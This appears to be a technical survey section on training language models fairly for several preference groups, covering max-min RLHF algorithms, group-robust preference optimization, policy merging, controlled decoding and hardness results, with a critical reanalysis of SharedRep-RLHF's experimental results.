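Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, studies a problem in which the rewards are known and the environment is not. A learner has m reward functions but doesn't know how actions change the state of the world. It can ask a simulator for the next state after any action. From one dataset, it must produce a policy within ε of the best for every weighted average of the rewards. Up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities, the number of simulator queries this requires is

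$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\;\log(em)\}$$

A single reward needs about SAH³/ε² queries, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is now the effective length of the task. Fifty rewards multiply this by at most log(50e) = 4.9, compared with 50 in earlier bounds for the same kind of simulator. The factor is smaller because similar weightings have similar optimal values, so the same data can be used for many of them.

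If each reward belongs to a group, the weightings include the dual weights, whatever their values. But the bound counts only queries about the environment, not queries about preferences. When a language model writes a single answer, the next state is the text so far plus the chosen word, so no simulator queries are needed. The bound could matter for long conversations, where users' replies are hard to predict, if the developer already had an accurate reward for every group.

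## Computing the max-min policy

A developer who knows every group's rewards exactly still has to find the policy that maximises the lowest group reward. This is easy if the policy can give any response any probability, because the dual form turns the problem into minimising a convex function of U weights. Training a real language model is harder, and some versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case.

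### Known rewards and unrestricted policies

The function to minimise is β 𝔼_x[log Z_λ(x)], and its derivative with respect to λ_u is group u's expected reward under π_λ. A multiplicative-weights update uses that derivative directly:

$$\lambda_u \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\lambda_u \exp\!\big(-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_u]\big)}{\sum_{v}\lambda_v \exp\!\big(-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r_v]\big)}$$

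Here η is the step size. A group's weight shrinks more when its reward is high, so weight moves towards the groups with low rewards.

In the earlier case, the large group wants the short answer, the small group wants the long one, and the reference policy gives the long one 80% of the time. Each group's reward is 1 for the answer it wants and 0 for the other, and β = 0.5. With equal weights, the two answers have the same weighted reward, so the policy is the reference policy, and the expected reward is 0.2 for the large group and 0.8 for the small one. With η = 2, the update multiplies their weights by e^(−0.4) = 0.67 and e^(−1.6) = 0.20. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.77 for the large group and 0.23 for the small one.

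| Updates | Weight on large group | Reward, large group | Reward, small group | Max-min value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.769 | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.359 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.379 | 0.389 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.385 | 0.389 |
| Exact solution | 0.847 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 0.388 |

The upper bound in the last column, β 𝔼_x[log Z_λ(x)], is at least the best achievable max-min value for any weights. The current policy can therefore gain at most the difference between the last two columns, even when the solution is unknown. This difference is 0.004 after three updates. Cai and colleagues describe a similar certificate, the duality gap, for games between two competing policies. With a step size η above about 7.7, the weights in this example would keep overshooting the solution.

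A language model has too many possible responses for the developer to compute Z_λ, so the developer has to estimate expected rewards from samples. The objective is also concave in the response probabilities but not in the network's parameters, so training can stall at a poor policy even when the weights are right. A full run of reinforcement learning for every change of weights would take a lot of compute, so practical algorithms update the policy and the weights together.

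### Training only on the worst-off group

At each step, MaxMin-RLHF estimates every group's expected reward, selects the group with the lowest, and makes one Proximal Policy Optimization update for that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The algorithm has no explicit weights, but this is the same as giving one group all the weight for one step. After a fixed number of steps, the algorithm returns the latest policy.

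The difficulty is that groups often tie at the solution. Suppose each step in the example above went all the way to the selected group's best policy. The large group is worst off at first, and its best policy gives the short answer 65% of the time. That makes the small group worst off, and its best policy gives the short answer 3% of the time. The large group is then worst off again, so the policy alternates between 65% and 3% forever, although the solution is 50%. Averaging the two policies gives 34%, so averaging does not fix the problem when steps are this large.

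Smaller steps do much better. Suppose each update moves the log-odds of the short answer a tenth of the way towards the value that is best for the worst-off group. Starting from the reference policy, the probability of the short answer passes 50% after 12 updates. The next update, for the small group, pushes it back to 43%, because that group's best policy is much further away. Four more updates for the large group bring it back to 50%, and the probability continues to cycle between about 42% and 52%. How well the worst-off group does therefore depends on when training stops. The large group receives about 81% of the updates in these cycles. As the steps shrink, its share approaches its exact dual weight of 85%, so each group's share of the updates takes the place of the missing weights.

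Halving the step size roughly halves the swings. Averaging the policies over a cycle also helps, and the averaged policy gives the short answer about 47% of the time. The max-min value of a mixture of policies is at least the average of their values, because the mixture's expected rewards equal the average of theirs and its KL penalty is no larger than their average penalty. Another remedy is to keep explicit weights and change them gradually. Near the solution, the groups' weights then stay close to their dual values, 0.85 and 0.15, and the policy no longer switches between favoring one group and the other.

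Chakraborty and colleagues list an impossibility result, the algorithm and experiments as their contributions, but no convergence guarantee. The swings may have been small in their experiments because Proximal Policy Optimization limits how far each update can move the policy.

Guarantees for such games often apply only to the average of all the policies visited during training. Cai and colleagues call last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the solution, more desirable. The last-iterate results they survey concern games between two policies, so those results don't automatically apply to a game between a policy and a set of group weights. For language models, using an average policy means storing several versions of the model and drawing one at random for each response. Averaging the versions' parameters leaves only one model to store but generally produces a different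 policy.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids reward models by working with the loss from Direct Preference Optimization. For group u, let L_u(π) be the average of −log σ(βh) over the group's comparisons, where

$$h=\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}$$

The method minimises the largest L_u. It keeps a weight α_u for each group, and each iteration has three steps:

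1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset. Let u be its group.
2. Multiply α_u by exp(η_α × (N/N_u) × the loss on that comparison), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Change the policy's parameters to reduce the loss on that comparison, with the gradient multiplied by α_u N/N_u.

The factor N/N_u compensates for group size. A group with 1% of the data comes up once in 100 iterations, but each of its comparisons counts 100 times as much.

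*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* proves convergence when the loss is convex in the parameters. This holds if the developer trains only the last layer and the reference policy is uniform. After T iterations, the expected worst-group loss of the averaged parameters exceeds the minimum by at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}\cdot\frac{N}{\min_u N_u}\Big(B_\theta^2B_\phi^2+U B_\ell^2\ln U\Big)}$$

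B_θ, B_φ and B_ℓ are upper limits on the length of the parameter vector, the length of the feature differences and the loss. If B_θ = B_φ = 1 and one of two groups supplies 1% of the data, getting within 0.1 of the minimum takes about two million iterations according to this bound. Choosing a group at random with equal probability, and then one of its comparisons, would reduce that to about 40,000. This figure includes a factor of U that appears in the proof for equal sampling but is missing from the printed theorem. The researchers still preferred the proportional version because they found it more numerically stable.

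These figures count training steps, which can reuse the same comparisons. They don't measure the sampling error in a small group's data, which remains however long training runs. The guarantee also applies to the average of the parameters, but the published algorithm returns the final parameters.

The method also differs from MaxMin-RLHF by adding the user's group to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. MaxMin-RLHF has to find one policy for users whose group is unknown. The paper proves that, without limits on the policy, the solution is each group's own best policy. The weights therefore matter only because the groups share a limited set of parameters.

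### Equal losses and equal rewards

Minimising the worst loss doesn't necessarily raise the lowest reward, because the group with the largest loss may just have the noisiest preferences. Suppose group 1 picks the first of two responses 60% of the time and group 2 picks it 90% of the time. The lowest possible losses are 0.67 for group 1 and 0.33 for group 2. A model that predicts 60% for both has losses of 0.67 and 0.55. Group 1 has the larger loss even though the model fits it perfectly, so minimising the worst loss doesn't improve the model's predictions for group 2. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would fix this, but the developer would have to estimate that loss from the group's own comparisons.

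The synthetic experiments in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* include a case where the two measures diverge. The paper uses 300 comparisons, repeats each test with 20 random seeds, and in the unequal settings gives one group 20% of the data. In the main tests, both groups have the same reward for every response, but their features are coded in opposite orders. The groups compete only because one set of parameters has to fit both codings.

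An appendix describes tests in which the groups have the same features but want different things, which is closer to the problem of max-min fairness. When one group's preferences were harder to learn, a variant of the method with a squared loss had a lower worst-group validation loss than its non-robust counterpart but a higher worst reward error. This error is the true reward of a group's best response minus that of the response the learned parameters select. The researchers attribute the result to overfitting, but overfitting would normally raise the validation loss too. A mismatch between loss and reward seems at least as likely. The version with the logistic loss improved both measures.

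The researchers also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each country had 309 to 712 comparisons, in which its most popular answer was preferred over another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, the robust method with the squared loss had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary training with the same loss. The researchers plotted these results but didn't give exact values.

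The two worst-performing countries were groups 2 and 5, and training increased their weights. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt, with 570 comparisons, and Japan, which had the most data. China had the least. The starting model was already less accurate for groups 2 and 5, so correcting only for the amount of data would have missed the problem.

The paper also proposes a milder objective that combines a weighted average of the groups' losses with the worst loss, so every group keeps a minimum weight. For example, if the average weights two groups equally and the worst loss makes up half of the objective, each group's total weight is at least 0.25.

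### Combining models that already exist

If a developer already has policies trained for the separate groups, Wang and colleagues' MPO can combine them with the product formula given earlier. It finds the weights with a multiplicative update like the one at the start of this section. Each step samples a prompt and m responses from the reference policy, calculates how probable each response is under every group's policy, and adjusts the weights. The method then uses the average of the weights over all steps. (The published pseudocode leaves out a division by π_ref that the objective requires.)

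Before taking the minimum, MPO subtracts β log Z_u(x) from group u's rewards, where Z_u is the normalising constant of the group's own best policy. This term equals the penalised reward that the group would get from that policy, so the difference is the negative of the group's alignment gap. MPO therefore minimises the largest gap instead of maximising the lowest reward. The subtraction removes the unknown constants in the learned rewards, but not the differences in scale that arise because some groups answer more consistently than others.

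Changing the objective can matter a great deal. In the earlier example where group 1 strongly prefers response d and group 2 slightly prefers e, ordinary max-min gave the groups expected rewards of 0.50 and 0.13. The exact solution of MPO's objective gives d 89% of the time and yields expected rewards of 0.91 and 0.106, largely avoiding the 16-to-1 sacrifice.

The error in MPO's weights has a part that shrinks as 1/√T and another that depends only on m. More steps do not reduce the second part, because the logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate. Under further assumptions, bringing the KL divergence between the exact and the computed policy down to δ takes a batch of order 1/δ² responses.

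The constant in this result depends on how much the trained policies differ from the reference, and it could be huge for long responses. If training makes each of a response's 100 tokens (words or parts of words) 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 14,000 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰). A few samples from the reference policy would probably miss the responses that matter most.

MPO also assumes that every policy started from the same reference model, used the same β and reached the optimum for its group. If a policy was trained on only 100 comparisons, its errors carry over into the mixture. Wang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and report that it matched or beat MaxMin-RLHF with significantly less compute. The reduction is largest when the separate policies already exist. However, generating text can take more compute. Sampling exactly from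 the product would require a sum over all possible responses. Combining the models' next-token probabilities avoids this sum but only approximates the product, and every model has to run for every token.

### Balancing the groups while the model writes

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) instead balances several objectives as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. The experiments use objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but group rewards could replace them. For each objective, the method needs a trained value function that predicts the final reward if the reference model completes the response from a given point.

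In the main experiments, the model generates 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. The value functions score all of them, a multiplicative update finds the least favourable weights, and the method keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score. It then repeats this for the next 16 tokens.

Calculating the weights adds little time. Generation took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same method with fixed weights. But both are about ten times slower than ordinary generation, which took 0.32 seconds. GPT-4o judged responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the worst-case win rate against the original model was 59.1%, compared with 57.6% for equal fixed weights. If it judged all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the advantage is uncertain. Fine-tuning the model on the method's outputs gave 57.9% at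 ordinary speed, which looks like the better tradeoff.

Son and colleagues prove that their weights and the corresponding randomised policy solve the max-min problem at each step, but the guarantee weakens in the practical version, which always picks the highest-scoring continuation. For example, if three options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) to two groups, then with equal weights the third option scores 0.4 and the other two score 0.5. The method therefore picks one of those two and leaves one group with nothing, whereas choosing between them at random would give each group 0.5 on average.

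The weight update is also flawed because it multiplies each continuation by its probability under the reference model, although sampling already accounts for that probability. If the typical token has a probability of 0.8 in one 16-token continuation and 0.6 in another, the more probable continuation counts about 100 times as much as it should relative to the other.

Son and colleagues also report that a strong KL penalty makes the weights more equal. In the exact solution, a stronger penalty can make them less equal. In the example with long and short answers, the large group's weight rises from 0.85 with β = 0.5 to 1 with β = 1. Son and colleagues' updates start from equal weights and take smaller steps when the penalty is strong, so stopping early would explain why their weights were more equal.

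The method's main limitation for groups is that it takes the minimum separately for each prompt, so a group that does well on most prompts still gets priority on the ones where it does badly. The unknown constants in the learned rewards also matter for each prompt, not just on average.

### Fitting shared traits and hidden groups

All these methods assume that the developer already has the rewards, the group labels or both. Learning shared traits makes the fitting problem non-convex, as an example with a single feature shows. Suppose a group's reward difference is b × w, and the group picks the first response 73% of the time. Both b = w = 1 and b = w = −1 fit perfectly, with a loss of 0.58. The midpoint between them, b = w = 0, has a loss of 0.69, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

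A non-convex problem can still be tractable. Gradient descent leaves the midpoint after any small disturbance and finds one of the two solutions. The NP-hardness mentioned earlier concerns the worst case, meaning that no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. A developer can avoid the factorisation by fitting all the θ_u together with a penalty on the sum of the singular values of the matrix they form. That problem is convex and favours solutions with few shared traits, although it does not enforce an exact number.

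Finding hidden groups can be intractable even without noise. A short proof uses graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a network one of U colours so that no two connected points match. Suppose each point is an annotator, and each two connected annotators make opposite choices on a pair of responses that no one else compares. Annotators can then share a reward function that explains all their choices only if no two of them are connected. Dividing them into U such groups therefore solves the colouring problem, which is NP-complete for three or more colours.

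The proof covers methods that assign each annotator to one group and look for the most probable fit, as MaxMin-RLHF does. If a valid division exists, the total loss can be arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise two opposite choices end up in the same group, and the total loss is at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Real annotators are unlikely to form such a pattern, and the proof needs as many features as there are connections. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering algorithm succeeded on simulated users, as described earlier, but this doesn't guarantee that it will succeed on other data.

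### Policies that cannot randomise

Max-min solutions often rely on chance. For example, a policy may give each of two opposed groups its favourite answer half the time. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, study the case where a single predictor for many groups must give a fixed answer to each input. They prove that, unless BPP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a nearly optimal predictor of this kind that also runs in polynomial time. If BPP = NP, randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if the learner knows every group's data distribution exactly, so more data would not help.

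The proof uses pairs of groups that see the same inputs but give them opposite labels. A coin flip is wrong half the time for every group, and no predictor can achieve a lower worst-group error. A fixed predictor can match this only if, for every pair, it labels exactly half of the shared inputs as positive. This is impossible with three inputs if one pair of groups shares inputs 1 and 2, another shares 2 and 3, and a third shares 1 and 3. Two of the three inputs must get the same label, so one of the groups that see those two is always wrong. In general, deciding whether a labelling can split every pair's inputs evenly is NP-hard.

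The theorem is about classification, but without a KL penalty, the same construction also works for a policy that chooses between two responses to each prompt. The result matters for developers who make a model always choose the most probable next word. A model that samples its words can already randomise, and a KL penalty makes the exact max-min policy random.

Drawing one predictor at random and keeping it does not give the same guarantee as drawing a new one for every input. Larsen and colleagues give an example with 50 groups in which each predictor is wrong 100% of the time on a different group. Drawing a new predictor for every input gives each group an error of 2%, but keeping any one of them leaves some group with an error of 100%. The same could happen to a developer who deploys one randomly chosen policy from a training run whose guarantee covers only the average across policies.

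When all groups would label each input the same way, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently turn a random predictor into a fixed one. Their method draws a predictor at random for each input and permanently keeps its answer for that input. Common inputs need separate treatment because one unlucky draw could affect a large part of a group's data.

Groups with conflicting preferences violate that condition, but drawing once per prompt still works if no prompt is too common. Suppose 50 groups have rewards between 0 and 1, and each group's prompts are equally likely. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 380 different prompts per group are enough to keep every group's average reward within 0.1 of its value under the random policy, with 95% probability. The hard cases arise only when groups have prompts concentrated on a small set, which is unusual for a general-purpose assistant.

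## What the experiments show for small groups

The proofs do not show whether shared structure helps a group with fewer comparisons than features. Mukherjee and colleagues tested SharedRep-RLHF against MaxMin-RLHF on three tasks, with minority groups supplying 1% to 20% of the comparisons. Scoring programs replaced human annotators.

| Task | Model trained | The majority wants | The minority wants | K |
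|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | GPT-2 | Conciseness | 70% positive sentiment, 30% conciseness | 2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80% brevity, 20% correctness | 80% step-by-step explanation, 20% correctness | 16 |
| Dialogue (Anthropic-HH) | TinyLlama 1.1B | 70% harmlessness, 30% helpfulness | Helpfulness | 2 |

For each pair of responses, the program recorded the one with the higher score as the group's choice, so the simulated annotations contained no errors. The reward models used features from a frozen GPT-2 or GPT-2 Large, and only SharedRep-RLHF added a shared layer before the groups' output units. The researchers also trained a max-min policy directly on the true scores to show what perfect reward models would achieve.

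Before these tests, they repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They report that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups' scores came close. That share isn't a general threshold, because a 1% minority in 100,000 comparisons supplies as many minority comparisons as a 20% minority in 5,000. It also doesn't hold in their main film review test, where the groups' tastes are different. In that test, the two groups' scores under MaxMin-RLHF were 0.150 apart at a 20% share and only 0.055 apart at 10%.

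### Scores of the worse-off group

Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise the minority's score, but max-min training is meant to raise the score of whichever group does worse. The last column of the table compares the lower of the two groups' scores under SharedRep-RLHF with the lower under MaxMin-RLHF. The scores exclude the KL penalty.

| Task and minority share | MaxMin: minority | MaxMin: majority | SharedRep: minority | SharedRep: majority | Change in the lower score |
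|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.445 | 0.687 | 0.693 | +0.242 |
| Reviews, 5% | 0.628 | 0.567 | 0.690 | 0.670 | +0.103 |
| Reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.592 | 0.706 | 0.767 | +0.114 |
| Reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.725 | 0.750 | +0.202 |
| Arithmetic, 1% | 0.239 | 0.405 | 0.310 | 0.598 | +0.071 |
| Arithmetic, 5% | 0.137 | 0.687 | 0.288 | 0.609 | +0.151 |
| Arithmetic, 10% | 0.194 | 0.574 | 0.293 | 0.587 | +0.099 |
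| Arithmetic, 15% | 0.317 | 0.538 | 0.277 | 0.530 | −0.040 |
| Arithmetic, 20% | 0.296 | 0.522 | 0.270 | 0.599 | −0.026 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | −0.119 | 0.017 | −0.329 | −0.210 |
| Dialogue, 10% | −0.057 | −0.221 | −0.030 | −0.244 | −0.023 |

SharedRep-RLHF does better in seven of the eleven tests and worse in the other four. With the true scores, the minority reached 0.808 and the majority 0.848 on reviews. The corresponding figures were 0.415 and 0.784 on arithmetic, and 0.032 and 0.442 on dialogue.

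### Film reviews

At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raises the minority's score from 0.590 to 0.687. The lower of the two groups' scores rises much more, because under MaxMin-RLHF the majority scores below the minority at every share. The majority's low score is odd, since a lack of data can hardly explain it: the majority wants only short reviews and supplied at least 80% of the comparisons.

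Both groups value conciseness, so their scores show where the minority's gain comes from. If both scores use the same measure of conciseness, subtracting 0.3 times the majority's score from the minority's and dividing the result by 0.7 gives the average sentiment score. At a 1% minority share, this score is 0.65 for MaxMin-RLHF and 0.68 for SharedRep-RLHF, and about three quarters of the minority's gain comes from shorter reviews. At 20%, sentiment is lower with SharedRep-RLHF (0.71) than with MaxMin-RLHF (0.74), so the minority gains only because the reviews are shorter.

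The researchers also report win rates, the share of prompts on which a policy's response outscores the response from the policy trained on true scores. At a 5% minority share, the majority's win rate is 34% under MaxMin-RLHF and 15% under SharedRep-RLHF, even though the majority's average score is lower under MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF's reviews probably varied more in length, with some very short and some very long. Average scores are the better guide here because the objective is defined by averages.

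### Arithmetic

On arithmetic, the minority scores lower than the majority under both methods at every share. At a 5% share, the minority scores 0.288 with SharedRep-RLHF, about double its 0.137 with MaxMin-RLHF. At 15%, however, the minority scores 0.277 with SharedRep-RLHF and 0.317 with MaxMin-RLHF, and the majority also does slightly worse with SharedRep-RLHF. At 20%, the minority scores 0.270 with SharedRep-RLHF and 0.296 with MaxMin-RLHF.

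The gain of "up to 20% in win rate" reported in the abstract comes from the test with a 5% minority, where the minority's win rate rises from 4.9% to 25.3%. When the minority's share is 15% or 20%, MaxMin-RLHF has the higher win rate, by 5.6 and 8.9 percentage points respectively.

The minority's score sometimes falls as the minority share grows, although it should rise if data were the main limit. MaxMin-RLHF's score falls from 0.239 to 0.137 as the share rises from 1% to 5%, and SharedRep-RLHF's falls from 0.310 to 0.270 between 1% and 20%. Chance differences between training runs could easily be this large. Mukherjee and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their ± values, which are at most 0.004 for this task, probably describe variation between test prompts.

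The gain at 5% is also hard to explain by the groups' shared interest in correctness. Correctness makes up 20% of each score, so the proportion of correct answers would have to rise by about 76 percentage points for correctness alone to raise the minority's score by 0.151. More likely, much of the gain came from better step-by-step explanations, which the majority did not ask for. The majority's comparisons could still have helped if the model learned length as one trait that the two groups value in opposite ways. Separate scores for correctness and style would settle this, but they were not published.

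### Dialogue

The dialogue test shows the clearest loss. At a 1% minority share, the majority is the worse-off group under both methods, and SharedRep-RLHF lowers its score from −0.119 to −0.329. If the published ± values are standard errors, this loss is about ten times its standard error, while the minority's gain of 0.055 is only 1.6 times its standard error. The average harmlessness score, calculated as for film reviews, falls from −0.15 to −0.48.

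Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that SharedRep-RLHF can serve the minority better without compromising the majority. Their evidence for the majority is its win rate, which rises from 41% to 43%. But a policy can win slightly more often and still have a much lower average score if it loses by larger margins. The conference version lists dialogue among its three tasks, but the dialogue results are in the preprint.

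The researchers describe this as a task where the statistical minority is not the worst-off group. That is true of the four policies trained on learned rewards, but the policy trained on true scores leaves the minority worse off, at 0.032 against 0.442 for the majority. Neither method brought the majority close to 0.442, although the majority supplied at least 90% of the comparisons. As with film reviews, the main failure is in the group with plenty of data.

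### What could have caused the differences

As shown earlier, the factorisation imposes no restriction with two groups and K of 2 or 16, so both methods can represent exactly the same rewards. Any systematic difference in their results must come from which of these rewards each method learns in training.

One likely cause is the number of training steps. The appendix lists reward-training settings for each task but not for each method. For dialogue, the settings are batches of 64 comparisons and three passes through the data. The dataset has 10,000 prompts, so with one comparison per prompt, a 1% minority supplies 100 comparisons. A separate reward model trained on these would get two updates per pass, or six in total, while the majority's model would get 465. At the listed learning rate, six updates can change each weight by only about 0.003. In joint training, the shared layer gets 471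 updates, and more than 200 of them use at least one comparison from the minority.

If the researchers applied these settings to each separate model, MaxMin-RLHF's reward model for a small group had too few updates as well as too little data. This would fit the arithmetic results, where the settings were the same and MaxMin-RLHF overtakes SharedRep-RLHF once the minority has more data and therefore more updates. In that case, training the separate model for longer would close part of the gap without any shared structure. Mukherjee and colleagues have released their code, so others can check this.

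The number of updates also affects the size of the learned rewards. Because the simulated annotators never make mistakes, the learned rewards can keep growing throughout training, and a group with few updates ends up with small rewards that barely vary and so can't rise much under any policy. If that group's reward is also the lowest, max-min training keeps optimizing for that group instead of the other. This could explain why MaxMin-RLHF did so badly for the majority on film reviews.

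Larger rewards also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. On film reviews, the researchers trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization and β = 0.05, so a method that learned larger rewards would move the policy further from the reference policy. Both groups' scores could then rise together, as they do at every share. Reward size matters less for the other two tasks because they used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which rescales the rewards for each prompt.

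The extra layer may also cause some accidental sharing, because gradient descent through two layers can favour solutions in which the groups' θ_u point in similar directions, especially if it starts from small weights and stops early. This should help most where the groups have most in common. If the scored traits are unrelated and equally variable, the cosine between the two groups' weights is 0.39 for both film reviews and dialogue, compared with the 0.06 calculated earlier for arithmetic. But SharedRep-RLHF raised the lower of the two groups' scores on film reviews and usually on arithmetic, and reduced it on dialogue, so overlap alone does not explain the pattern.

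The tests of different K values don't provide evidence of shared structure either. On film reviews, the minority's score was highest with K = 32, the largest value tried. On arithmetic, K made little difference when the minority share was 5%, and K = 8 was best when it was 10%. The labels and captions of these plots give different minority shares. With two groups, only K = 1 would restrict the rewards, and the researchers did not try it.

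SharedRep-RLHF also has an advantage because Mukherjee and colleagues chose K after comparing the groups' scores, and MaxMin-RLHF has no equivalent setting to tune. If the scores for four values of K differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean.

### Tests with many users

Personalisation methods usually model many more users than traits, so a low-rank model does restrict the rewards. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply much the same model as SharedRep-RLHF to individual users, with K shared basis rewards and the same limits on the weights. For a new user, they keep the basis fixed and fit only the weights. This tests whether other people's comparisons help someone who has supplied very few, and they report better predictions for new users than earlier methods.

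LoRe's training loss averages over each user's comparisons and then sums over users, so a user with ten comparisons counts as much as one with 1,000. SharedRep-RLHF weights every comparison equally, so a group with 1% of the data has about 1% of the weight in training the shared layer. LoRe's weighting gives unusual tastes more influence on the basis, but it also gives more influence to the noise in small samples.

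Because the weights are restricted, the model can fail to represent unusual users. Each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards, so if every basis reward favours short answers, no choice of weights can represent someone who wants long ones. Fitting more comparisons from that person would not help while the basis stays fixed.

The earlier methods that Bose and colleagues discuss also share structure between users. One, PAL, describes each user's ideal response as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes, and one version is a special case of LoRe's formula. Another, Variational Preference Learning, uses a neural network to turn a user's past comparisons into a short vector, which it feeds to a reward model that all users share. Beating these methods would show that LoRe shares structure better than they do, but not how much sharing improves on separate models.

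*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe and tries to separate what users have in common from where they diverge. According to the paper, such methods aim to predict choices more accurately than the original, unpersonalised reward model on datasets of diverse human preferences, such as PRISM and Community Alignment. A gain over that model could come from personalisation or from extra training on the new data. It is also weak evidence about the value of sharing structure across users, because separate models might improve on the original too.

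Pooled reward models failed minorities in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests but did almost as well as separate ones in Chidambaram and colleagues' poll simulation. A pooled baseline is therefore worth including. Mukherjee and colleagues did not include one in their tables, so their results don't show whether either max-min method would have served the worse-off group better than ordinary RLHF.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a simulation that suits shared structure much better than a two-group setting does. It defines seven attributes, each with two opposite traits, and gives each simulated user two traits, which makes 84 different users. If rewards are linear and opposite traits differ only in sign, seven directions are enough to represent all 84 users. Each trait belongs to 12 users, who each make 100 comparisons, so about 1,200 comparisons contain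 information about it. The simulation therefore leaves out the difficult case of a taste that only one small group has.

Real data are harder to use. PRISM covers about 1,500 people, but the way it was collected prevented them from responding to the same prompts. The reward factorisation method needs this overlap, so it could not be applied directly to the original dataset. Without overlap, a difference between two people's answers may come from their tastes or from the prompts they saw. LoRe can use such data because it relates prompts through their features, but its results then depend on how well those features describe the relevant differences.

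Existing datasets also can't show how people would judge a newly trained policy, because researchers usually can't go back and ask them. Bose and colleagues note that researchers therefore use language models as judges, and warn that these tend to favour common preferences and undervalue minority ones. This is a serious problem for max-min training because the evaluation would be least reliable for the groups whose treatment matters most. Measuring accuracy on a group's own held-out comparisons avoids the problem, but it tests the reward model, not the policy.

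### A test that would isolate sharing

To find out whether shared structure helps, researchers need to keep everything else the same. They could take ten simulated groups whose tastes combine three traits, and make sure that several groups share each trait. One group would supply 100 comparisons. The researchers would then train the same two-layer reward model, with K = 3, in three ways:

1. On the small group's 100 comparisons alone.
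2. On those comparisons together with the other groups' real comparisons.
3. On those comparisons together with the other groups' comparisons after replacing their choices with coin flips.

All three versions should have the same starting weights, the same number of updates using the small group's comparisons and the same tuning effort. If the second version predicts the small group's choices better than both of the others, the other groups' preferences must have provided useful information. If the third also beats the first, some of the gain comes from the training procedure. Repeating the second version with K = 10 would show how much the restriction to three traits contributes, because K = 10 does not restrict ten groups.

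Another test would keep the small group's data fixed at 100 comparisons while increasing the other groups' data from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000. If the groups share structure, the small group's reward model should improve and then level off, because its own weights still depend on 100 comparisons. A model trained only on the small group's data would not improve. Existing tests instead vary the small group's share of the data, which also changes how much data that group contributes.

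Simulated annotators can label test comparisons with almost no effort, and ten thousand comparisons would measure a reward model's accuracy for the small group with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Training takes more compute, but reward models on frozen features need little enough that they can be trained many times. Policy training could then begin with reward models whose accuracy for each group is already known. If scores vary between policy runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, five runs per method would give the difference between two methods a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a gain as large as the 0.15 reported for arithmetic.
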